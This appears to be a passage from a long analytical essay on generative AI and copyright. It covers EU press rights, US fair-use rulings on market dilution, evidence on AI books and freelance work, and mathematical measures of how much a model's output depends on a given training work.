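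The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025, and *Nikkei* and *Asahi Shimbun* followed. Under Japan's enjoyment rule, the outcome may depend on whether Perplexity used the articles for their facts or their expression.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The EU's Court of Justice is considering retrieval in a case about a local Hungarian news site. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Like Company runs free websites funded by advertisements. In July 2023 one of them reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. The answer mentioned critics of the plan and described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, none of which was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent,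 since a pool of that size could hold 1,875 cubic metres.

Like Company sued under a separate right that the EU gave press publishers in 2019 over the online use of their publications, not for copyright infringement. The right doesn't cover very short extracts. In a Google-funded study, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio, Guadamuz and colleagues (2026) argue that a paraphrased summary can fall outside the right for that reason.

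Advocate General Szpunar proposed a test with two routes to infringement. According to the CJEU, the first is a chatbot reaching an article by getting around an effective technical barrier such as a paywall. The second is an answer that reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. An answer that only relates the facts does not infringe.

Under the second route, an answer infringes only if it fails both the expression test and the demand test. A summary that keeps a reader away from the article by supplying a fact is lawful, and a recognisable phrase that leaves the reader wanting the article seems to be lawful too. This rule applies the legal correction to the diversion ratio, and a judge could use it by comparing one answer with one article, without waiting for traffic data.

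Paraphrasing alone does not make an answer lawful under Szpunar's test. He also rejected Google's argument that publishing an article openly gives chatbots permission to reuse it. He would hold a provider responsible if infringing answers are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent them. But he doubted that the dolphin answer infringed. That answer might still have kept a reader away from the site, since a false summary can satisfy a reader who doesn't know it's false. The judges have not ruled yet.

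### Length limits, links and licences

Limiting the length of answers would do more to reduce copied expression than to recover lost visits. Even a few words, such as "the bridge is closed," can end a commuter's search. For a long investigation, a short summary may work more like the old Google News extract and lead people to the article. Since Google's summaries reduced clicks most when they came first, moving them below the links might recover more visits than shortening them. The experiment didn't test this, because Google chose each summary's position and may have put summaries first for the questions they answered best.

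Links inside the answer bring publishers little traffic, according to Pew's figures. They let readers check claims, and they satisfy licences that require credit, such as Wikipedia's. But a publisher can't support itself on clicks from one reader in a hundred.

Licences pay publishers for some of the visits they lose but do not bring those visits back. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay *The New York Times* at least $20 million a year, and *The Wall Street Journal* valued OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp at more than $250 million. In May 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* that member states may give press publishers a right to fair payment for authorising online services to use their publications.

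A small publisher may have no such choice. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises Szpunar for assuming that publishers can bargain with a company like Google, and says no competition authority has found that they can. The newspaper in the bridge example would be one of five interchangeable sources, so Google could do without it.

Payment is easier to calculate for retrieval than for training, because the system can record which pages it fetched for each answer. Suppose a news site earns one cent in advertising per visit. At 0.23 lost visits per summary, a fee of about a quarter of a cent per summary would cover the sites' combined loss. But if the system writes the answer from only two of the five newspapers, a fee for each fetched page pays only those two. The other three also lose readers but receive no fee, because the system copied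 nothing from them.

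## New works that compete with the originals without copying them

Three of the five newspapers in the bridge example lost readers to a summary that took nothing from them. Novelists and illustrators fear the same kind of loss on a much larger scale. Someone who wants a thriller can buy one written by a language model, and it may contain no sentence, character or plot from any existing book. Such a book passes the expression test, but a human author may have lost a sale to it. Whether judges should hold that lost sale against the model's developer is one of the most disputed questions before Judge Stein. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reports that at least 44 of the 56 outside briefs discuss it.

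### Market dilution in *Kadrey*

Judge Vince Chhabria stated the theory most fully in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He saw three ways training could hurt authors. A model could reproduce their text, developers could avoid paying for training licences, or people could use the model to produce so many competing books that the originals sell less. He called the last of these market dilution.

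Under the fourth fair use factor, only harm from substitution counts, so sales lost to a harsh review do not. Chhabria reasoned that a reader who buys an AI-written romance instead of a human-written one has substituted one for the other, even if the two books share no expression. Earlier judges rarely had to consider this because they usually compared one original with one new work. A single similar book takes very few sales from the original, but a language model can generate millions of such books.

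He expected AI competition to hurt some authors more than others. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, while lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson might not. AI books would hardly affect sales of Agatha Christie's novels but could prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. He thought news reports and gardening manuals were more vulnerable than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

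Meta relied on *Sega v. Accolade*, in which Accolade copied Sega's code and then lawfully sold competing games. Chhabria distinguished that case because Accolade's games gained nothing from the creative expression in the code, whereas a model writes better for having learned from well-written books. Meta had also justified copying whole books by arguing that they train a model better than parts of books do. Chhabria accepted this argument under the third factor, but added that it also hurt Meta's case, because a better model is a stronger competitor.

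The thirteen authors still lost, because they had barely mentioned dilution and Meta's expert had found no effect on their sales after the release of Llama 3. They asked Chhabria to infer the harm, as the Second Circuit had done when the Internet Archive lent out scanned books. He refused because readers plainly might take a free copy of a book instead of paying for it, but dilution requires a longer chain of inferences. He left four questions for future plaintiffs:

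1. Can this model write competing books, or will it soon be able to?
2. Do those books compete in the same markets as the plaintiffs' books?
3. How many sales do the plaintiffs lose as a result?
4. How much smaller would the threat be if developers could not copy the plaintiffs' books?

The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed a similar theory a month earlier, while admitting that the theory was "uncharted territory". The Office worried that thousands of AI-written romance novels would take sales from the human-written ones in the training data and make them harder for readers to find. It also treated competition from works in a similar style as a possible harm, although copyright does not protect style.

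### Schoolchildren, Joan Didion and *Bridgerton*

Two days before Chhabria's ruling, Judge Alsup had rejected the theory in *Bartz*. He assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing works, but held that objecting to this was no different from objecting that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing works. He wrote that copyright does not exist "to protect authors against competition". Chhabria called the analogy inapt, because no school gives one person the means to produce countless books.

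The two judges disagreed about whether quantity matters. Chhabria accepted that the law might tolerate a little indirect competition, but thought a large amount was different. OpenAI (2026), in its motion against the authors suing it, argues that if a harm falls outside copyright, a larger amount of it does too. It cites Leval's example of a student who got the date of Roosevelt's polio from a snippet instead of buying the book, a lost sale that did not count. On OpenAI's argument, a reader who buys a different love story has also taken nothing that belongs to the first author.

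The two readers differ because the date of Roosevelt's illness does not depend on the biography, while the AI-written love story may depend on a model whose developer copied thousands of romances. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, whose experiment on readers appears below, develop this point. If a thousand people read Barbara Cartland and write romances, they compete with her without infringing, because reading makes no copy. A developer does make copies and needs a defence for them, so a judge may consider the effects of excusing the copying.

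The U.S. government offers a better analogy here than schoolchildren. As Sag recounts, it pointed out in a September 2026 filing that the teenage Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. She later sold books in the same broad market. The government suggested that under the dilution theory she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published. Chhabria could still reply that one writer can't produce nearly as many competing works as a model can.

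Of the 56 outside briefs, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and 8 support neither, according to Kang, who works for Authors Alliance, one of the groups supporting OpenAI. The Association of American Publishers warned of lost revenue and visibility, and entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre novelists would worry about the company "substituting for them on Amazon". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answered that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep non-infringing romances off the market. Authors Alliance warned that a rule made for AI would end up applying beyond AI.

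Lawyers are also arguing over dilution in California. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the theory in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic in *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Technology trade groups told another judge in *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026) that the theory misconstrues fair use. The law firm Pryor Cashman filed a brief for the recording industry and music publishers on market harm.

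Matthew Sag takes a narrower position. He calls dilution a speculative collective harm that individual rights fit poorly, but he allows that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances. An example on his website shows where the limit suggested by "expressive" might fall. He imagines a model trained only on the *Harry Potter* novels that reliably writes new stories with J.K. Rowling's protected characters, settings and plots. He thinks it would be artificial to ignore those stories when judging the training. By contrast, a story about an unrelated school for wizards would take readers from Rowling without giving them her expression.

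Judge Stein must follow the Second Circuit instead. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, a recent fair use opinion by Leval emphasises whether a new use makes "the protected expression of the original" available to the public. That wording favours OpenAI on dilution, though Leval was not considering a machine that produces millions of works.

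### Would readers choose the machine's version?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether AI writing is good enough to compete. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 per passage to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. The writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of a real passage, and had no time limit.

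The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They bought the e-books, cut them into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. The training data left out the real passages that the writers had been asked to imitate.

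Readers saw one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. Together they made 10,920 choices.

| Readers | Prompted model, closer style | Prompted model, better written | Fine-tuned model, closer style | Fine-tuned model, better written |
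|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The percentages are the shares of choices that went to the AI passage. The researchers mainly report odds ratios, which look more dramatic. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds ratio is

[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))².

A value of 0.74 gives about 8.1, so the reported odds ratio of 8.16 means that trained writers chose the AI passage about three-quarters of the time, not eight times as often as the human one. The same formula gives the figures for prompted models in the table.

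The fine-tuned models beat the human imitators on style for 29 of 30 authors and on quality for 28, without copying much wording. On a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, their passages scored between 0.16 and 0.23 against the originals. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. The researchers estimate that the writers in the study would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though a person would still need to shape the generated text into a novel.

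Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that even famous authors may face substitution, contrary to Chhabria's expectation. But their experiment tests only whether a machine can replace an imitator, because the human passages came from writing students imitating Han Kang, not from Han Kang herself. A reader waiting for her next novel might prefer the machine's imitation to a student's without wanting to read either.

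Readers also judged short passages without knowing the source, and the researchers say they can't tell whether labeling the source would change the result. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. However, the prompted models are two years old, and general readers already thought those models' passages were better written 57 percent of the time. In a *New York Times* quiz with more than 86,000 readers, 54 percent preferred the AI passages.

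The researchers think tuning a model on one writer's books to imitate that writer should not be fair use. For general models, they suggest allowing the training if the developer blocks imitations of individual authors, or perhaps if it prominently labels the output as AI-written. They admit that people might buy labelled books anyway if they are cheap enough.

### Three times as many books

Imke Reimers, an economist who helped measure the effect of Google's scanning on book sales, has also studied the book market since chatbots arrived. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 a month by late 2025. Releases were already rising before ChatGPT, but much more slowly, having fluctuated between 80,000 and 100,000 a month in 2020 and early 2021.

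Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, ran books through AI-detection software and found AI-written text in more than half of the titles released in 2025. Readers used those books less than others, and average ratings and sales ranks fell. Most of the gap in use arose because people who publish AI-written books tend to attract fewer readers anyway. The number of modestly popular books still rose because many more books came out.

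The economists then estimated how much readers gained, using a nested logit model, a standard tool for studying choices among many products. In its simplest form, each book has an appeal δ, and the share of readers who choose book j is

s_j = e^(δ_j) / (1 + Σ e^(δ_k)),

where the 1 stands for buying nothing. Readers' total benefit rises with the logarithm of the bottom line. A book with little appeal adds little to that sum, so even a huge number of weak books may not help readers much. The nested version puts similar books into groups, so that a new book takes more of its sales from its own group. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, an earlier version of the paper, put the gain to readers at 7 percent in 2025. The revised abstract says only that it was modest.

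Authors who were publishing before language models arrived have released more books since then, and their output of books without AI text has held steady. That is evidence against the fear that AI will quickly discourage people from writing. But output can hold steady while income falls, especially for people who would write anyway. Figures for established authors also can't show whether newcomers, the group Chhabria was most worried about, are giving up.

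### Pictures, freelance work and programmers' questions

Evidence from other creative markets shows more displacement. Lam and a co-author (2025) compared how sales and production of creative goods such as images, music and writing changed where generative AI arrived and where it did not. Buyers treated AI products as substitutes for non-AI products, and producers made less non-AI work, but the quality and variety of what was sold rose. Buyers of stock pictures may care less about who made them than readers care about who wrote a novel, which would explain why the effect is clearer than in the book study.

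Freelance work has also declined. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs on a large online freelancing platform had fallen by 21 percent compared with posts for jobs that AI could not easily do. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators appeared. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found a smaller effect when they followed individual freelancers on Upwork. Writers and others in occupations exposed to AI got 2 percent fewer jobs and earned about 5 percent less.

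These losses are real, but most of them fall outside the fourth factor, which protects the market for the copied work. When a company asks a chatbot for a product description instead of hiring a copywriter, the copywriter loses a commission for a new text, not a sale of an existing one. Stock photographs are different because the customer decides not to license a picture that the photographer already owns.

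Programmers answer each other's questions for free on Stack Overflow, so competition from ChatGPT would reduce activity there rather than sales. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the chatbot was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent relative to those sites. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found that visits to Stack Overflow also fell, but found no similar decline in Reddit's programming communities, perhaps because people go there partly for company.

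When programmers stop asking questions in public, the site's volunteers lose no money. The losers are later readers, who find fewer answers, and AI developers, who have fewer to train on. Most answers explain how to make a program work, which copyright does not protect, so the legal correction to the diversion ratio would exclude most of this loss. AI can therefore shrink a public resource without giving any copyright owner much of a claim.

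### One hundred lost sales among 20,000 titles

Suppose readers buy 1,000 AI-written thrillers in a year, and 10 percent of those buyers would otherwise have bought one of 20,000 thrillers by human authors. The diversion ratio is 0.1, so human authors lose 100 sales. Spread evenly, the loss is 0.005 sales per title. If it all fell on 1,000 little-known titles, each would still lose only a tenth of a sale.

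No author could detect a loss that small. Suppose each title normally sells 200 copies a year. Chance alone would move that figure up or down by about 14, the square root of 200, so an author would have to lose roughly 28 copies before the drop stood out. If each title loses 0.005 copies for every 1,000 AI thrillers sold, that would take 5.6 million AI thriller sales. By then human authors as a group would have lost 560,000 of their 4 million yearly sales, or 14 percent. Real sales vary far more than this, so the group would lose even more before any one author could prove a loss.

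An economist who studied all 20,000 titles together could detect the loss much sooner, because random rises and falls largely cancel out across titles. Judges can look beyond one developer's sales by considering widespread copying. But the statute concerns the market for the copyrighted work, and each plaintiff owns only a few of the 20,000. This is why Sag's objection that individual rights fit a collective harm poorly matters in practice.

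A class action could add the losses together, though Judge Stein has not yet certified the authors' proposed class. Even if he does, the class would include biographers, novelists and playwrights, whose markets may have suffered very different amounts of harm. *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), the authors' main brief, relies instead on the rules that OpenAI must prove the absence of harm and that judges may infer harm without figures. The public version redacts the authors' estimate of how many new books contain AI text.

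### Harm from this training or from any capable model

Even a proven loss of 100 sales would not show that copying caused it. Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which developers trained language models without copyrighted books, not with a world that has no language models. A model trained only on old books and licensed text might still produce saleable thrillers. If 700 of those had sold instead of 1,000, human authors would have lost 70 sales anyway, and the unlicensed copying caused only the other 30.

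The figure is smaller still for a single book. If OpenAI had left one novelist's thriller out of the training data, its model would probably have written almost the same thrillers, and they would have sold just as well. Copying that thriller would therefore have caused almost none of the 100 lost sales, even though copying thousands of thrillers might have caused 30 of them.

This problem affects the best available sales evidence in the OpenAI case. OpenAI reports that its economist, Gregory Leonard, found no systematic fall in sales of the authors' books after it launched its products, and no significant effect on the prices he examined. He also compared more than 100 of their books with books OpenAI had not used for training, and found no significant difference in sales trends. According to OpenAI, the authors criticised his analysis but offered none of their own.

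Leonard's comparison would show whether a model takes sales from the particular books it learned from, perhaps by summarising them or imitating their authors. It could not show dilution, because an AI-written thriller competes with every other thriller, including those the developer never copied. If dilution had cut sales of all thrillers by 14 percent, Leonard would still have found no difference between the copied and uncopied ones. He also looked at the authors' sales over time, which could have shown such a fall, but many other things affect sales, and he left out books that sold too little to analyse, which Chhabria expected to suffer most.

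The best-selling authors suing OpenAI are also poor candidates for a dilution claim. OpenAI argues that readers choose their books for the author's name, and that nobody has shown that anyone bought an AI-written book instead. The strongest evidence would have to come from little-known authors in popular genres, who can seldom afford years of litigation.

The reader experiment comes closest to measuring what copying contributes. Fine-tuning on one author's complete works raised the share of choices that went to the AI passage by a median of 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality. The experiment does not show how much copyrighted books contributed to the original GPT-4o, because the researchers had no version trained without them.

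A model tuned on one novelist's work also concentrates the harm on her. If 1,000 people buy thrillers written in her style and 10 percent of them would otherwise have bought one of her 12 books, she loses 100 sales, or about 8 per book. She can point to the copying that made the imitations possible, but she still has to persuade a judge that sales lost to an imitation of her style count as harm.

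If developers learn to build better general models from old books, licensed text and machine-written examples, the gap between those models and ones trained on copied books will shrink. Human authors might then lose far more sales than they do now, while the share attributable to copying under Chhabria's comparison falls towards zero. Copyright could do little about those losses, because developers could cause them without unlawfully copying anyone's book.

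### Lost licence fees

Authors can avoid some of these difficulties by claiming as their loss the fee that the developer should have paid for training. If they show that such fees exist, they do not have to find readers who bought a competing book instead of theirs. A common objection is that this argument is circular, because a judge must first decide that the owner was entitled to a fee.

In 1994 the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees against Texaco's fair use defence. Texaco's scientists had photocopied journal articles, and the Copyright Clearance Center already sold licences for photocopying. In 2006 the court refused to count lost fees against a publisher that had reproduced small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead, because the use was transformative. A market for licences therefore isn't enough to make lost fees count, and a judge who finds training transformative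 will probably follow the Grateful Dead case.

*Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* argues that a training market now exists as plainly as the photocopying market did. It cites more than 120 publicly disclosed licences between content providers and AI companies, well over $1 billion in payments for books, and the Copyright Clearance Center's new AI licences. The Copyright Alliance lists agreements that record labels and Getty Images have made with AI companies. But the $1 billion includes compensation for past training, and Anthropic's settlement alone came to $1.5 billion. Anthropic agreed to that sum to end a lawsuit over pirated copies, and it may be far more than the company would have paid for the right to train.

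OpenAI replies that licensing individual books makes little economic sense because negotiating would cost more than the value any one book adds to a model trained on up to tens of trillions of tokens. Sag agrees that collective licensing, which works for millions of songs, won't scale to billions of rights, but he accepts that a market is growing for access to a few concentrated sources, such as Reddit.

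Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, which suggests that it expected to find sellers, but it learned that publishers usually don't hold the right to license books for AI training. Individual authors do, and no organisation licensed those rights for them collectively. Chhabria refused to treat lost licensing fees as harm because, in his approach, developers pay those fees after losing on market dilution. Still, he found it hard to believe that a licensing market would not develop if developers had to pay. He added that if they used out-of-copyright books instead, that would show they had not needed the copyrighted ones as badly as they said.

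The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) objects that requiring licences would reduce competition among developers, because only the largest technology companies might be able to afford them. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, told Judge Stein that the unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem, according to Kang.

The fee for any one book might be small. A novel of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, so if a developer split $1 billion equally across 10 trillion tokens of training text, the novelist would get about $13. Books are worth more for training than the average web page, as Meta's staff said, so a negotiated price would probably be higher. Anthropic's settlement paid roughly $3,000 per book.

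## Mathematical criteria for whether an output depends on a given work

A novelist who wants a share of licence fees, or damages for lost sales, will be asked what her book contributed to the model. The counterfactual test compares the model's output with what it would have been if the developer had left the book out of the training data. Computer scientists have defined this comparison mathematically in several ways. Some definitions measure how much an existing model depends on a text, and others set a limit on that dependence that a developer can build a model to meet.

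### With and without the document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the counterfactual memorisation of a training document x as

mem(x) = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x).

A document's counterfactual memorisation is the difference in average accuracy between models that trained on it and models that didn't. Accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly when it sees the real text before each one. If models that trained on an article predict 62 percent of its tokens and models that didn't train on it predict 41 percent, the article's counterfactual memorisation is 0.21.

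Two training runs differ by chance, so comparing a single pair of models would reveal little about the effect of one document. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not, so they could score every document using the same 400 models. They repeated this for news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia.

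Unusual text, such as a news item printed entirely in capitals (0.65), scored highest. Reports of specific events came next, and template articles about stock options scored about 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more duplicates tended to score lower (correlation −0.39). Extraction rates usually rise with repetition, so the two measures can rank works in opposite orders. If forty sites reprint the bridge article, a model that never saw the newspaper's own copy learns the text from the reprints, and the difference between the two averages shrinks. Measuring dependence on the article itself would require removing all forty-one copies.

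The same 400 models also show how much training on one document affects predictions about another. A news agency report about Pope Benedict XVI's memoir ran on two websites, and training on one copy raised accuracy on the other by 12 percentage points. Most documents had almost no effect on any particular text.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses this definition, but the experiment is hard to repeat at commercial scale because a developer would need hundreds of full training runs. The models had about 112 million weights, roughly one six-hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 70B.

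### A limit measured in bits

In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who, unknown to each other, write identical poems. Both poems are original, because neither poet copied. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a definition on this idea. For each copyrighted work C, they compare the model p with a "safe" model trained without C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

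p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

With k = 0, no output is more likely than it would be from a model trained without the work. With k = 10, an output can be up to 1,024 times as likely. Even then, a long passage from the work remains very unlikely, because a model trained without it has almost no chance of producing it. The definition also allows for a user who pastes in an article and asks the model to repeat it, since a model trained without the article would repeat it too.

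Training a separate safe model for every work would be impossible, so Vyas and colleagues train only two. They split the data so that each copyrighted work falls in one half, and train a model on each half, q₁ and q₂. Whichever work is in dispute, one of the models has never seen it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two probabilities, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

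p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the smaller values. Suppose only the first model trained on the bridge article, and that "The bridge had been" has just four possible continuations:

| Continuation | First model | Second model | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| humming for weeks before anyone measured it | 60% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.00025% |
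| closed since Monday | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| built in 1931 | 16% | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| painted green | 4% | 10% | 4% | 10% |

The smaller values add up to 0.4, so rescaling multiplies each by 2.5. The first model reproduces the newspaper's sentence 60% of the time, while the combined model does so about once in 400,000 attempts. No output is more than 2.5 times as likely under the combined model as under either original model, so k is log₂ 2.5, about 1.3 bits.

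Vyas and colleagues added copies of two pictures to an image generator's training set until the copies made up about 2 percent of it, and the generator reproduced both pictures. They then used a variant of the method that rejects an image if the full model assigns it a far higher probability than one of the models trained on half the data does. It rejected 3.5 percent of images, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model was a copy. For a language model with 350 million weights, the average k was 0.23 bits per token, compared with about 3.2 bits of total uncertainty. Over 50 tokens, that k would multiply a chance of about one in 2^161 by roughly 2,700. The combined model also predicted text slightly better than the models trained on half the data.

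The method requires training two models and running both for every answer. *Anchored Decoding* doesn't require splitting the training data. It combines a strong model with one trained on permissively licensed text, and the user sets a limit on how far the output can diverge from what the permissively trained model would produce. Methods of this kind usually require both models to use the same tokenizer, but the best permissively trained models don't share one with the strong models.

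Near access-freeness limits only what a model outputs. Vyas and colleagues accept that a model could hold its whole training set in its weights and still satisfy the definition. Satisfying it would therefore not address the Munich court's finding that memorisation in OpenAI's models was itself an infringement.

### How protected text can still come out

Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that the two-model method can fail completely to prevent copying. Suppose a prompt describes the bridge article's ideas without using its wording, and the first model answers with the article every time. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is then zero for every answer except the article, where it is the second model's one in a million. Rescaling raises that probability to one, so the combined model recites the article every time. The theorem still holds because k for this prompt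 has risen to about 20 bits, which is enough to allow copying with certainty.

Fixing k for all prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because each answer can reveal up to k bits. At one bit per answer, someone could reconstruct 5,400 characters of text, stored at eight bits each, from about 43,000 answers. Cohen proved this with an artificial model that hides its training data in seemingly random output, but he accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. He also describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator. Repeating a picture's original caption raised the chance of getting a copy from 0.4 to 13.6 percent, but the result is less conclusive because they had altered the protective method.

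Cohen also discusses an objection from Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who point out that "you would have copied the work from somewhere else" is no legal defence. Cohen agrees, because a developer that trained on a work plainly had access to it. On his view, the method helps only by making an output less likely to resemble the work.

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, argue that limits of this kind restrict too much. If only the regional newspaper discovered that a loose cable made the bridge hum, the second model would not have learned the cause, and the combined model would suppress that fact along with the newspaper's sentences, though copyright protects only the sentences. A developer could train the safe model for that article on its facts. But the combined model must also stay close to the safe models for every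 other work, and any of those that had not learned about the cable would make it suppress the fact again.

The limits can also permit too much. A model trained on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, but not on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, could still reproduce her expression, because Warhol's pictures contain it. Elkin-Koren and colleagues would rather use algorithms to measure how original each element of a work is compared with earlier works. They acknowledge that this research is at an early stage.

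### The clean room

Cohen's alternative adapts the clean room from reverse engineering, where engineers avoid copying a product by building a compatible one from a description of what the original does, without ever seeing the original. Cohen imagines a user working with a model trained after a copyrighted work and everything that stems from it have been removed from the data. The user is β-blameless if, whichever work is removed, they have at most a β chance of producing something substantially similar to it. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any copyrighted work with the real model.

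He proved that a developer can meet this standard with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single training item can change the result. The data must also be "golden", meaning that no more than one item stems from any copyrighted work. A golden dataset could include the *Abbey Road* album cover or a parody of it, but not both. The guarantee is

κ = (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ,

where N is the number of copyrighted works the data draws on, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Take ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10 percent risk of copying would need a β of about three in a billion. (Cohen gives about one in a million, which does not fit his formula.) He guesses that a careful person can keep β somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion. Stephen King, who might accept only a one-in-a-billion risk, would need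 a far smaller β, and Cohen suggests that he could simply not use the model.

Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a general model is "hopeless". Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless, but experts can check how often a work appears in the training data. He therefore proposes that the provider should pay for an infringing output when the copied work appears there too often. That rule could be useful even without his framework, because it gives developers a reason to remove duplicates.

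### Quotations, characters and style

| | Widely quoted passage | Novelist's character | Novelist's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual memorisation, removing one document | Low, because other copies remain | Low if fan fiction and reviews remain | Close to zero |
| Near access-freeness, two halves | No protection if both halves contain it | No protection if both halves contain the character | Style survives |
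| Clean room with golden data | Protected, but only one source may stay in the data | Protected, but only one source may stay in the data | No restriction |
| Copyright | Often protected | Sometimes protected | Not protected |

The two-model method works worst on widely quoted passages. If reprints put the bridge article in both halves of the training data, and both models reproduce it 60 percent of the time, so does the combined model, with k equal to zero. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping related works before splitting the data, or splitting it into one more part than there are copies, which would mean forty-two models for forty-one copies.

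Characters are harder because the wording changes from one source to the next. If OpenAI left out *A Game of Thrones* but kept fan sites and episode recaps, ChatGPT could probably still summarise the plot. Its summary would not depend on the novel's text, yet Judge Stein thought a jury could find such a summary infringing. Cohen's definition handles this by removing everything that stems from the novel. But someone would have to decide which reviews, parodies and encyclopedia pages stem from it, and software can't make that legal judgment for billions of pages.

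When an output imitates an author's style, the measured dependence varies with how many of the author's works the test removes from the training data. Vyas and colleagues treat each work separately because nobody can own a style. If a model is tuned on all twelve of a novelist's books, removing one would probably barely affect its imitations, but removing all twelve would undo the tuning. A test that removes all of an author's books would therefore detect strong dependence even when the output copies nothing that copyright protects.

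### Estimating influence without retraining

Nobody can retrain a commercial model for every work in a lawsuit, so researchers estimate what retraining would show. This is called training data attribution. Most methods derive from influence functions, which *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) explains in outline. The influence of training document x on output y is roughly

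∇L(y) · H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here the gradient ∇L(x) shows how the model's error on x changes as each weight changes, and ∇L(y) does the same for the output y. If the two point the same way, training on x made y more likely. The Hessian, H, corrects for interactions between weights. It has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10²¹ for a model with 70 billion weights. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists ways to approximate H. Other researchers leave it out and compare the two gradients directly. The June 2026 paper on bidirectional optimisation adjusts the model slightly towards and away from an output, then ranks training documents by how much the model's error on them changes.

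Other methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. Each contributor's credit is the average amount by which the result improves when they join, over all the orders in which contributors could join. An exact calculation for 20 artists requires training a model on each of more than a million subsets of the artists. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) replaces those training runs with an approximation for image generators that takes less compute.

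The proper way to check any of these methods is to remove data, retrain the model, and see whether the method's predictions were right. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) says that researchers also rely on indirect tests because retraining takes so much compute. One such test is whether a method can trace a fact to its source. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses invented facts, which a model can only have learned from the documents that state them.

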